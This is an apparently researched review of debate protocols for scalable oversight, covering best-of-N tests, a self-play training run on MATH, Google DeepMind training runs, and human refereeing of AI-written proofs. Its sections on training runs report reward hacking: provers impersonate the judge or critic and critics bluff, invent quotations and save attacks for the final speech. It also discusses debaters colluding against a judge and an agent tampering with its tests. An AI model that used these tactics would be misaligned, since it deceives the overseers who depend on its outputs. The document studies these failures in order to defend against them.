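The comparison favors debate, because the researchers matched the thinking to a single exchange, while each solution's debate score drew on 50 critiques and, in the longer version, 1,000 rebuttals. Debate's loss on Lean is therefore stronger evidence than its wins elsewhere. The Lean result still rests on fewer than 18 problems, although the pattern was similar when the researchers averaged over three judges. They also repeated the tests on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet solved in some but not all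 of 50 attempts, and found the same general trends.

### Optimising the critic

On all three tasks, selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to the prover's accuracy compared with using an unselected critic. The same was true of selecting rebuttals. This suggests that a developer could train only the prover and instruct a model to criticise solutions.

Gould and colleagues leave open whether optimising the critic helps. When the prover is only lightly optimised, a better critic can't improve results much. If a prover solves a problem 30% of the time, even a perfect judge choosing between two of its solutions would get a correct one only 51% of the time. A mildly optimised critic barely changes the order of the solutions, and a strongly optimised one depends on so few critiques that the estimates become noisy. On LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, optimising the critic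 appeared to help slightly, but the 95% intervals were too wide to rule out chance. The benefit might also appear only on harder questions, or after the prover has learned to beat an ordinary critic.

A follow-up analysis in the comments on the post offers another explanation. Extra critiques can make a solution's score more reliable through averaging, or they can include a more damaging attack. The analysis found a large effect from averaging and almost none from the stronger attack, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. In the worked tree, a judge that saw one random critique of each proof would prefer B whenever it drew the vague critique of B, which is half the time. Averaging both critiques puts A ahead every time. The "unoptimised" critic in the experiment already benefited from averaging, so it was much stronger than a single critique would be.

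A stronger critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, mainly because it was better at finding numerical counterexamples. In one question, the prover had guessed a formula for how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critic tested the formula on a centre with two neighbours and wrongly calculated that the formula's answer, 6, was right. The judge scored the solution at 0.59. A stronger critic calculated the true answer, 4, and the score fell to 0.

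Gould and colleagues count this as a successful counterexample, but the true answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach a neighbour, one to return, and three more on average to reach the other neighbour. The critic was right that the formula is wrong, but the judge rejected it because of a calculation that was also wrong. A critic selected for getting solutions rejected could use a wrong calculation to get a correct one rejected too.

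### What selection leaves out

Best-of-n stays close to what the model would normally write. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far optimisation moves a model. The divergence is zero when every output is as likely as before. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.40 for best-of-10 and 2.05 for best-of-20. A divergence of 10 takes about 60,000 samples. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further, because each step starts from the model produced by the previous step.

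Gao and colleagues nevertheless found a reason to trust best-of-n as a substitute for training. They optimised models against an imperfect scorer and treated a larger scorer's results as the true scores. Plots of the true score against the imperfect one were fairly similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fitted one formula to both best-of-n and another way of shifting a model towards high-scoring answers. Gould and colleagues therefore expect the direction of their results to carry over to training better than the exact accuracies, but they acknowledge that the comparison is less straightforward when two players respond to each other, because the earlier work had one player and a fixed scorer.

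Best-of-N also can't show habits spreading from one question to another, because it treats every question separately. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that fools the judge on any problem. A pool of 50 solutions has only a 5% chance of including it, and selecting it would not make it more common on the next problem. In training, the model would produce the phrase about 100 times in 100,000 attempts, and each reward would make it more frequent. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's training runs without a critic, the prover learned to write comments impersonating the judge or the critic. Kenton and colleagues found these comments in almost all its answers by 60% of the way through training.

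Gould and colleagues consider success with best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for a debate protocol to work in training. It may not be necessary, because training can teach a critic objections that it would never have produced in 50 attempts. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not train alongside the prover was no better than no critic, whereas an unoptimised critic had seemed to be enough under best-of-N.

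## Training on the MATH dataset: better answers and worse verdicts

Lennie Wells and colleagues (2026), in a project at the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, went beyond best-of-N selection and trained a model through debate on competition mathematics. The model's solutions improved, but as a critic it learned to attack correct work, and a weak judge increasingly accepted these attacks.

### One model in two roles

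Training used self-play, in which a single model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both prover and critic under different instructions. The two roles had opposing rewards based on the judge's verdict, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution. Training updated the model on its speeches in both roles but never changed the judge.

The problems came from the two hardest of the five levels of MATH, a collection of school competition problems with known answers. The researchers used these answers to measure the prover's accuracy but did not show them to the judge. In the short version of the debate, the prover wrote a solution, the critic attacked it and the judge decided. In the long version, the prover wrote a rebuttal and the critic gave a final response before the judge decided. Both debaters reasoned privately before their first speech. Each speech and each piece of private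 reasoning could be at most 768 tokens long, a little over 500 words of ordinary English.

The prover could defend whatever answer it had reached, but the critic always had to oppose it. Wells and colleagues had found that two provers with no assigned answers often wrote essentially the same solution, then agreed or argued about trivial details.

Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems and cost about $2.50. A run of 100 steps therefore cost about $250, far less than the best-of-N experiment.

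### The expected floor and ceiling

For comparison, the researchers trained the prover without a critic in two ways. They expected RLVR to perform best because its rewards come from the known answers. In the other method, which they called consultancy, the judge marked the prover's solution. They expected this to perform worst because the prover can learn to exploit a weak judge's mistakes.

Other experiments support this expectation. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on grade-school problems with only a judge's verdict as the reward. One of the judges was Llama 3.1 8B, which was also the weak judge for Wells and colleagues. Over 150 steps, the share of the smaller model's answers that this judge accepted rose from 60% to 88%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 30%. When the reward came from the known answers instead, the smaller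 model still gained little, but the larger one gained 5.4 percentage points. The larger model showed no clear improvement with any judge.

In one of Wang's examples, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. A fairly strong judge accepted a solution that found each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A critic could expose the error in one line.

With Llama as the judge, the methods ranked as Wells and colleagues expected. The prover's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run, and both versions of debate finished between consultancy and RLVR. With a second copy of the Qwen model as the judge, the four methods gave nearly the same results. This judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start, so its verdicts were nearly as good as the answer key. This is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps when it classifies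 solutions better than the judge does.

### How the critic learned to win

The verdicts got worse as the answers got better. In the long debates with Llama, the share of correct verdicts fell steeply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution. It used strong, emotional language and kept repeating that the solution was inadequate or was not a complete proof. MATH problems ask only for a final answer, so the lack of a complete proof is a poor objection.

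In the long debates, the critic also learned to hide its attack until the end, which Wells and colleagues call a back-stab. Suppose the prover correctly answers 252 to the earlier question about three-digit numbers containing a 7. The critic first says that the solution looks right, which leaves the prover with nothing to rebut. It then declares the solution wrong in its final speech, when the prover can no longer reply.

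Self-play training made a judge more accurate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but in that experiment one debater always argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. A trick that worked regardless of the truth would have helped both debaters about equally. In the MATH experiment, only the critic benefited from making the judge more negative.

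### Attempts to restrain the critic

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate for this behaviour. One cause is that the rules don't reward the critic for honesty. Suppose a solution is correct, and the judge accepts it 95% of the time when the critic agrees with it, but only 20% of the time after a harsh attack. The critic's average reward is then 0.05 for agreeing honestly and 0.80 for attacking.

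The other cause is that the critic speaks last, which may help it even when it has nothing new to say. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous speeches because an earlier experiment found that judges can favour the second speaker.

As one remedy, the group suggests penalizing the critic heavily if the prover can show that a criticism is unfounded. But on a task without an answer key, the same judge that the criticism had just misled would have to decide whether the prover was right, and the prover would have a reason to call every criticism unfounded.

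The group also suggests having both sides give their final statements at the same time. This would stop the critic from tailoring its last speech to the prover's, but either side could still save a new argument for the end, when the other side can't answer it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a response to the project by a former competitive debater, proposes borrowing two rules from American policy debate. The first bars new arguments in the closing speeches, and the second has the side defending the proposal speak first and last.

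In the discussion of that post, Ethan Elasky revived an idea from the 2020 human debates of letting a debater give up a little of its reward for another round. Suppose each extra round deducts 0.1 from the prover's reward. If answering a late attack would raise the chance of acceptance from 20% to 60%, the round is worth taking. A prover with a wrong solution might expect its reply to add only five percentage points, and so would decline it. The scheme therefore depends on sound replies impressing the judge more than empty ones. David Africa, another former debater, objected that extra roles and rules would make the game harder to analyse and might weaken the benefits of self-play.

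A developer could also try to make the judge harder to fool, for example by using several judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested panels of three to seven. When people's votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. None of the panel methods significantly improved the accuracy of model judges. The debaters in that study weren't trained to win, so a panel facing a trained critic could do worse.

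Wells and colleagues say it is unclear whether such changes would produce a robust set of rules or subtler failures would keep replacing the ones they fixed. Kenton and colleagues also saw their critics come to dominate the debates, but limited the length of critiques instead.

### Why the prover kept improving

A prover can learn from a judge that rejects most of its solutions, because training compares its attempts with one another. For each problem, the prover makes eight attempts, each in a separate debate. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If harsh criticism lowered all eight rewards by the same amount, the advantages would not change.

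Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a correct solution and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If k of n attempts are correct, the average advantages are:

correct attempt: (1 − k/n) × (a − b)

wrong attempt: −(k/n) × (a − b)

The difference a − b is Youden's J, one of the judge scores introduced earlier. As long as J is positive, training favours correct solutions on average, even if the judge rarely accepts anything. The table shows an example with eight attempts, five of them correct, and invented acceptance rates.

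| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 30% | 5% |
| Verdicts that are right | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Average advantage of a correct attempt | +0.225 | +0.056 |
| Average advantage of a wrong attempt | −0.375 | −0.094 |

Late in training, the judge is right less than half the time, but it still pushes the prover towards correct solutions, a quarter as strongly as it did originally. Learning also slows because the judge now rejects all eight attempts on about 28% of such problems. When that happens, all the advantages are zero and the prover learns nothing from the problem.

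*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same condition for a family of training methods that also rescale the advantages within each group. As long as J is above zero, accuracy keeps improving, and errors in the verdicts mainly slow the improvement.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) provides some support from programming tasks, where the researchers added random errors to the reward. When the reward rejected 5% of correct programs and accepted 5% of wrong ones, the trained model's best average score on the programs' tests was 0.892. When it rejected half of the correct programs but still accepted only 5% of the wrong ones, the score was 0.896. With both error rates at 50%, J is zero, and the score was 0.781. Most of these figures come from single runs, so only the drop to 0.781 is large enough to mean much.

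However, a critic's attacks are not random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, concludes that the damage depends less on the number of errors than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. Wrong solutions that the judge accepts are especially dangerous, because the prover can learn to write more of them. The prover gains nothing when the judge rejects a correct solution, which may be why its accuracy kept rising while the critic was misleading the judge.

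False rejections can still train the prover to write wrong solutions if they fall mainly on one kind of correct solution. Suppose that after harsh criticism the judge accepts short, correct solutions to a problem 10% of the time and long, polished wrong ones 15% of the time. J is then −0.05 for that problem, and training favours the wrong solutions.

A positive J across a set of problems doesn't rule this out. Suppose the prover gets six of eight attempts right on an easy problem and two of eight on a hard one. A judge that accepts every solution to the easy problem and rejects every solution to the hard one accepts six of the eight correct solutions and two of the eight wrong ones. Its J is 0.5 overall, but the prover learns nothing, since all the attempts at each problem get the same reward. To predict whether training will help, a researcher has to compare how the judge treats right and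 wrong attempts at the same problem.

### Whether the verdicts matter

Wells and colleagues think the critic's unfounded criticism may be their most important finding. They also raise the argument that a developer might not care that the critic lies if users will see only the prover's solution.

A developer without an answer key cannot directly see whether the solutions are improving. The developer can see the prover's reward, but it can fall either because the solutions are getting worse or because the critic is getting better at fooling the judge. Wells and colleagues could tell these cases apart only because they had the answers.

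Another concern is that the model that learns to reject correct work as a critic is the same one users will rely on for solutions. In the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Africa warned that training a model to act as an aggressive debater could give it bad habits outside debates. Researchers could test for this by asking the trained model to review correct solutions in an ordinary conversation and counting how many it rejects.

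### How strong the evidence is

The published curves come from a single random seed, so the order of the methods with the weak judge could partly be luck. Wells and colleagues saw similar patterns in other runs but had not done a larger analysis. Three repeats of all four methods would cost about $3,000 by their estimates.

The group had also spent more time improving the instructions for debate than for consultancy, which may account for some of debate's lead. They had not yet tested the effect of a note in the debaters' instructions that encouraged debaters to seek the truth. Of the missing comparisons, they were most interested in one with a critic that does not learn. Without it, they could not tell whether training the critic had helped the prover or had only made the criticism harsher.

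The choice of problems is also a weakness. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had nearly mastered both solving MATH problems and judging solutions before training. They think this is why the group limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. A model that keeps running out of space can become more accurate by learning to write more briefly, without getting better at mathematics.

Accuracy can also rise because a model's answers become more consistent. A model that answers the same problem several times may sometimes give its preferred answer and sometimes a less likely one. In one of Wang's experiments, 50 steps of training raised the accuracy of randomly sampled answers by 23 percentage points. When the model always chose the most likely next word, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had mostly taught the model to give the answers it already preferred.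 Either effect could explain part of the improvement on MATH. But both could also occur in the runs without a critic, so they don't by themselves explain why debate did better than consultancy.

The evidence that critics learn unfounded criticism is stronger. Such criticism appeared with both judges and is easy to see in the transcripts, and the rules directly reward it. The group has since begun testing debates in which the judge compares two solutions. If the judge must choose one, a speech that only makes the judge more negative about both no longer helps either side.

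## Google DeepMind's training runs on competition problems

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a better outcome after training a stronger model on harder problems than those in the MATH experiment. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable and the prover's accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but both declined without one. The result depended on keeping critiques very short.

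### The problems, the models and the reward

The problems came from a private collection similar to the AIME. The researchers trained on half of them and kept the other half for validation. A single model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both prover and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller public model that stayed the same throughout.

The judge solved about 66% of the private problems with one attempt at each. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* lists the judge's score on the 2025 AIME as 63.1% when it reasons before answering, so the private problems were about as hard for it as the real contest.

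The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. The prover's reward r was the share of verdicts in its favour, which is less erratic than a single verdict, and the critic received 1 − r. If six of the eight accepted the solution, the prover got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Both debaters could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote. The judge was told to decide whether the final answer was right, to ignore persuasive language, and to expect the critic to look for flaws even in correct solutions. It also had to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it. This rule guards against invented theorems, but it fits badly with scoring by final answer, because it could lead the judge to reject a correct answer that cites a real theorem.

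Kenton and colleagues compared three protocols:

1. The prover writes a solution, and the judge rules on it. This is ordinary RLAIF.
2. The critic replies to the solution, and the judge reads both.
3. The prover also answers the critique before the judge rules. This rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution.

RLVR again served as an approximate ceiling.

To train several speeches at once, the program picked one speech at random for each problem. It generated the earlier speeches once, wrote several versions of the chosen speech, and continued each version to a verdict. The model learned only from the differences between those versions. Because the speech was picked at random, about half of each batch in the second protocol trained the model on solutions and half on critiques.

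### What happened without a critic

When the judge saw only the solution, the prover's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily.

By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the prover's answers contained comments impersonating the judge or the critic. The prover also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and declared problems flawed. The judge also became less careful. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it often just repeated the prover's steps.

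In the problem from one published transcript, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. At lunch, a colleague learns that letter 8 has been typed and wonders how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The prover counted 2⁷ = 128 possible piles, because any of letters 1 to 7 might still be there. It treated letter 9 as always arriving next and being typed first.

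But the secretary may already have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the older letters have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. The prover padded its solution with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted its wrong answer of 128. A critic could have exposed the error with one sentence about letter 9.

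The decline is not peculiar to Gemini models, as Wang's runs on grade-school problems showed.

### What the critic changed

With a critic, the reward rose more slowly and the judge's correlation with the truth stayed steady. Accuracy peaked higher and remained near that peak. Late in training, the prover still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not impersonate the other participants.

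In one debate, the problem reduces to finding the smallest possible value of E × F, where E is the sum of three positive numbers whose product is 1, F is the sum of their reciprocals, and E + F = 8. The prover showed that E must be at least about 3.62 and gave the product at that value, 15.86, as its answer. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that no three positive numbers that meet these conditions give this value of E. The judge checked the objection and rejected the answer. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, which is close enough to make the wrong answer look plausible.

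The critic also objected to correct work. In one logarithm problem, the prover found the right answers, 64 and 1/4, and then checked a special case separately. The critic called this check contradictory, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. It learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether numbers had to be real, but this seldom won a majority of votes.

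Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the critic. In one, it had to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. In the other, it had to present the strongest evidence against every solution. The critic ended up behaving the same way under both because, either way, it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

### Recovering 45% of the gap

| Training method | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
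|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.63% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.74% |
| RLVR | 77.30% |

The peak was 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with debate, and 77.30% with RLVR. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and the RLVR peak (2.11 of 4.67 percentage points).

The published intervals imply that the share recovered could be anywhere from about a sixth to three-quarters. Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption also makes them overconfident that debate has the higher peak, to which they give a 99.87% probability.

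The comparison uses only four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one RLVR run. Taking the peak of a noisy curve also tends to overstate accuracy. This probably favours debate slightly, since a curve that stays near its maximum has more chances of a reading that is high by chance than one that rises and falls.

### Why a steady result matters more

Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than the two-point gain. They could find the peak of each run only by comparing the prover's answers with the answer key. A developer without a key would see the reward still rising and might continue training long after accuracy had started to fall. With debate, it matters much less when training stops, once accuracy has levelled off. A developer who trained past the peak would gain more than 2.11 points from debate, because the accuracy of a prover trained without a critic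 would already have fallen.

In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say that preventing hacking also matters because a coding agent that earns reward by tampering with its tests might learn to get round its users' intentions more generally. They hope debate would prevent this by catching the tampering during training. The mathematics experiment did not measure whether the prover behaved better on other tasks.

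A difference in learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, complicates the comparison. The researchers cut the rate to a quarter for debate to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch went to solutions. The prover therefore changed more slowly, which could have delayed its discovery of tricks. Slower learning may not explain everything, since the prover trained with a critic reached a higher peak and stayed there. But the three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so none of them tested the lower learning rate. Another run without a critic at that rate would show how much of the stability came from the critic.

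The researchers also checked whether the debaters were still improving. Because the win rate could stay steady if both sides were improving at the same pace, they matched provers against critics from points 5% earlier or later in the run. Later provers tended to do better against a given critic until about 40% of the way through the run. The critic stopped improving consistently after about 25%.

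The training runs showed no clear cycles of the kind Irving and colleagues had worried about, in which debaters forget how to refute lies. Looking for such cycles is a less demanding check than the one Buhl and colleagues describe, where the critic keeps training against a frozen prover.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues tested whether longer debates help a judge that can solve little by itself. They switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words. According to Google, switching off reasoning alone lowers Flash-Lite's score on the 2025 AIME from 63.1% to 49.8%. The word limit would probably have lowered it further.

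The judge's correlation with the truth held up best in debates with a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with only the solution. The prover's accuracy followed the same order. Training with a rebuttal under the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with only a critique under the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already holding up, the rebuttal had made no difference.

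The weakened judge's correlation started lower, but with a rebuttal it fell at about the same rate as the normal judge's did with only a critique. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. The earlier calculation with Youden's J gives a reason to expect this, because a weak judge that still favours correct solutions slows learning but keeps it moving in the right direction.

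The debates were worse than one would expect from the accuracy figures. The critic mostly bluffed, invented quotations from the solution, and falsely claimed that the prover had misread the problem. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes. The prover used bold text, capitals and accusations in its rebuttals.

Even so, the judge seemed to examine the mathematics more closely when it also had a rebuttal. In one example, the prover had correctly solved a pair of equations. The critic named no error but urged the judge to check a derivative. The prover replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the answer.

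This result differs from that of Elasky and colleagues, whose smallest judge did worse after rebuttals. Their critics could agree with a correct solution, and no debater had learned to win. In the training runs, the prover often had to answer false criticism because the critic so often attacked correct solutions. A rebuttal is more likely to help in that situation, which may explain the difference, though neither experiment tested this.

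### Provers told to give wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues also ran experiments in which they instructed the prover to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. The reward still depended on the judge's verdict, so the experiments tested whether training would override the instructions.

At first the prover followed its instructions, sometimes clumsily. It once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in text the judge could see. Another problem was to find the smallest whole number n for which n and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different after rounding down. The prover's method found no solution, so it just answered 1,024. The judge at first wrongly recalled 1,024 as the known answer, but then worked out that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2 and rejected the solution.

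As training continued, accuracy recovered to about the usual peak for each protocol. With the weakened judge and no critic, the prover took about 20% of the run to learn to ignore its instructions, and then began hacking the judge. The researchers suspect that it was easier to win by solving a problem correctly than by making a wrong answer convincing.

In one test with the weakened judge, both debaters were told to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge often believed it. The judge's verdicts were worse than in an ordinary debate, but the prover's accuracy still peaked at about the same level. This result resembles that of the MATH experiment.

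Prompting a model to misbehave produces only a mild form of misbehaviour, since the model has not learned to pursue a bad aim. Kenton and colleagues also warn that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both sides are trying to win. Models that already shared a harmful aim could cooperate to fool the judge. The hope is to start training before models are inclined to cooperate in this way.

### Persuasion carries over to new problems

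A model usually earns more reward on the problems it trained on than on new ones. This gap was much larger with RLVR than with an AI judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained on 20% of the original training problems, the gap widened considerably with RLVR but only a little with the judge without a critic.

The reward here measured success with the judge, not mathematical accuracy, so a small gap does not necessarily favour AI judges. The researchers conclude that a model can transfer a way of convincing the judge to new problems more easily than it can transfer mathematical skill. A geometric method helps only with certain problems, while a comment impersonating the judge can work on any of them. Even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach the prover a trick that it uses on every problem.

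### Critics trained with the answers

The critic's reward levelled off early, perhaps because it could not recognise more errors or because it could not convince the judge of those it had recognised. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues used a fixed prover, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only the critic, with rewards based on the true answers.

In one version, the critic marked each solution right or wrong and earned a reward when its mark was correct. It learned to do this reasonably well on validation problems. In the other version, the critic improved slowly. It earned a reward only when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

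The critic could therefore learn to recognise errors, but had much more trouble getting the judge to act on them. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too resistant to changing its verdict, or that its verdicts may vary too much for the critic to learn what works. Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic must classify solutions better than the judge, but a critic can meet that condition and still fail to improve the verdicts.

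### Cheaper remedies that did not work

Kenton and colleagues also tried to reduce judge hacking without a critic. In one test, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it judged better. The idea was that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to reject, but the prover hacked this judge faster than the ordinary judge. The judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness. This suggests that comparison alone will not prevent hacking in the two-solution debates that Wells and colleagues are testing.

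In another test, the prover had to write short, numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary runs and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The judge also still had to find the faulty step by itself, a task that a critic does in the theoretical protocols.

Preliminary debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and neither did the runs with a fixed critic described earlier.

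### Why critiques had to be short

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies until it won on almost every problem, and the prover's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour long arguments, and the critic learned to exploit this. Speaking second also gave the critic an advantage, because it could tailor its attack to the solution, while the prover had to write something that would withstand any attack.

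Kenton and colleagues tried limiting critiques to 50, 100 and 150 words. The critic's instructions stated the limit, and the reward fell in proportion to the number of words above it. The limit also applied to rebuttals, but not to the original solution or to private reasoning. All three limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated debates, but the prover's accuracy stayed stable.

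The limit makes bluffing less effective but does not make the critic honest. Kenton and colleagues report that the critic still wrote in capitals and told the judge that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Since users will receive only the prover's first answer, the researchers accept that a critic may lie, much as a lawyer argues a case regardless of guilt. But they had hoped for more substantial arguments, and they regard hacking by the critic as one of the method's main drawbacks.

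The word limit hinders the critic more for some errors than for others. A critic can point out a missed case or give a small counterexample in 100 words, and in doubly-efficient debate it only has to identify one faulty step. But some errors take several lines of calculation to demonstrate, and a judge that sees only a compressed version may not be convinced. If so, the prover can keep earning rewards for those errors. Kenton and colleagues did not measure how many useful objections the limit prevented.

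Choosing a limit is also harder without an answer key, because a developer cannot easily tell better criticism from more effective bluffing. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead current models to hack the judge unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

### Why the MATH experiment turned out differently

The two experiments used similar rules but very different models, problems and limits.

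| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder levels of MATH | Private problems similar to the AIME |
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | No stated limit |
| Length of critique | Up to 768 tokens, a little over 500 words | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words |
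| Last speech in the longer debate | Critic | Prover |
| Judge's verdicts during training | Got worse | Held steady with the normal judge and a critic |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Their model had more to learn in both roles than the Qwen model, which had nearly mastered MATH before training. They also updated all of their model's parameters, which they list as another difference.

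Problem difficulty probably explains some of the difference in what the prover could learn, but not the critic's behaviour. In the preliminary runs without a word limit, the Gemini critic also learned to win by misleading the judge, even though the problems were hard for it. The word limit therefore better explains the stable verdicts. In the MATH experiment, critics could write at least three times as much as the longest critiques at Google DeepMind, and they spoke last in the long debates.

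It is unclear why the prover's accuracy collapsed when the Gemini critic had no word limit but kept rising in the MATH experiment, even as the verdicts got worse. The Gemini critic won on almost every problem, so the prover's attempts may have received nearly identical rewards, in which case training would have done little to favor correct solutions. In the MATH experiment, the judge may still have accepted correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Repeating that experiment with 100-word critiques would test how much of the difference comes from length alone.

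## Research-level proofs: how they are checked today and what debate could add

In the training experiments, every problem had a known answer, though the judge could not see it. AI systems now prove theorems that nobody had proved before. These proofs have no answer key, so somebody has to check the argument itself.

### More proofs than readers

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, recount that five mathematicians checked the proof themselves and published a shorter version the same day. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes two later results. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. On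 20 November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

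About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Readers of the other 55% have only the prose.

### Thirty referees for 39 solutions

The most careful recent test of human checking is the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems from their own unpublished research. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

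1. Mathematicians contributed ten problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Several leading models had failed to solve them in a preliminary test.
2. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help.
3. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it.
4. They graded it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The organisers then settled on one verdict.

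A gap counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to see the correction.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
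| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because of a technical fault. Of the 39 solutions, 17 received one of the top two grades, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. Stronger models have appeared since, so how the solutions failed is now more informative than the success rate.

The solutions often gave routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest one too briefly. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem. On a problem about random processes, it cited a result as holding everywhere, but the result allows rare exceptions, and ruling them out was the main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

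Sometimes even the specialists could not settle a step. One of ProofCouncil's solutions relied on a supposedly known fact about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, but the referees could not find it in the literature. They thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time on how to prove it, then debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The organisers rejected the solution.

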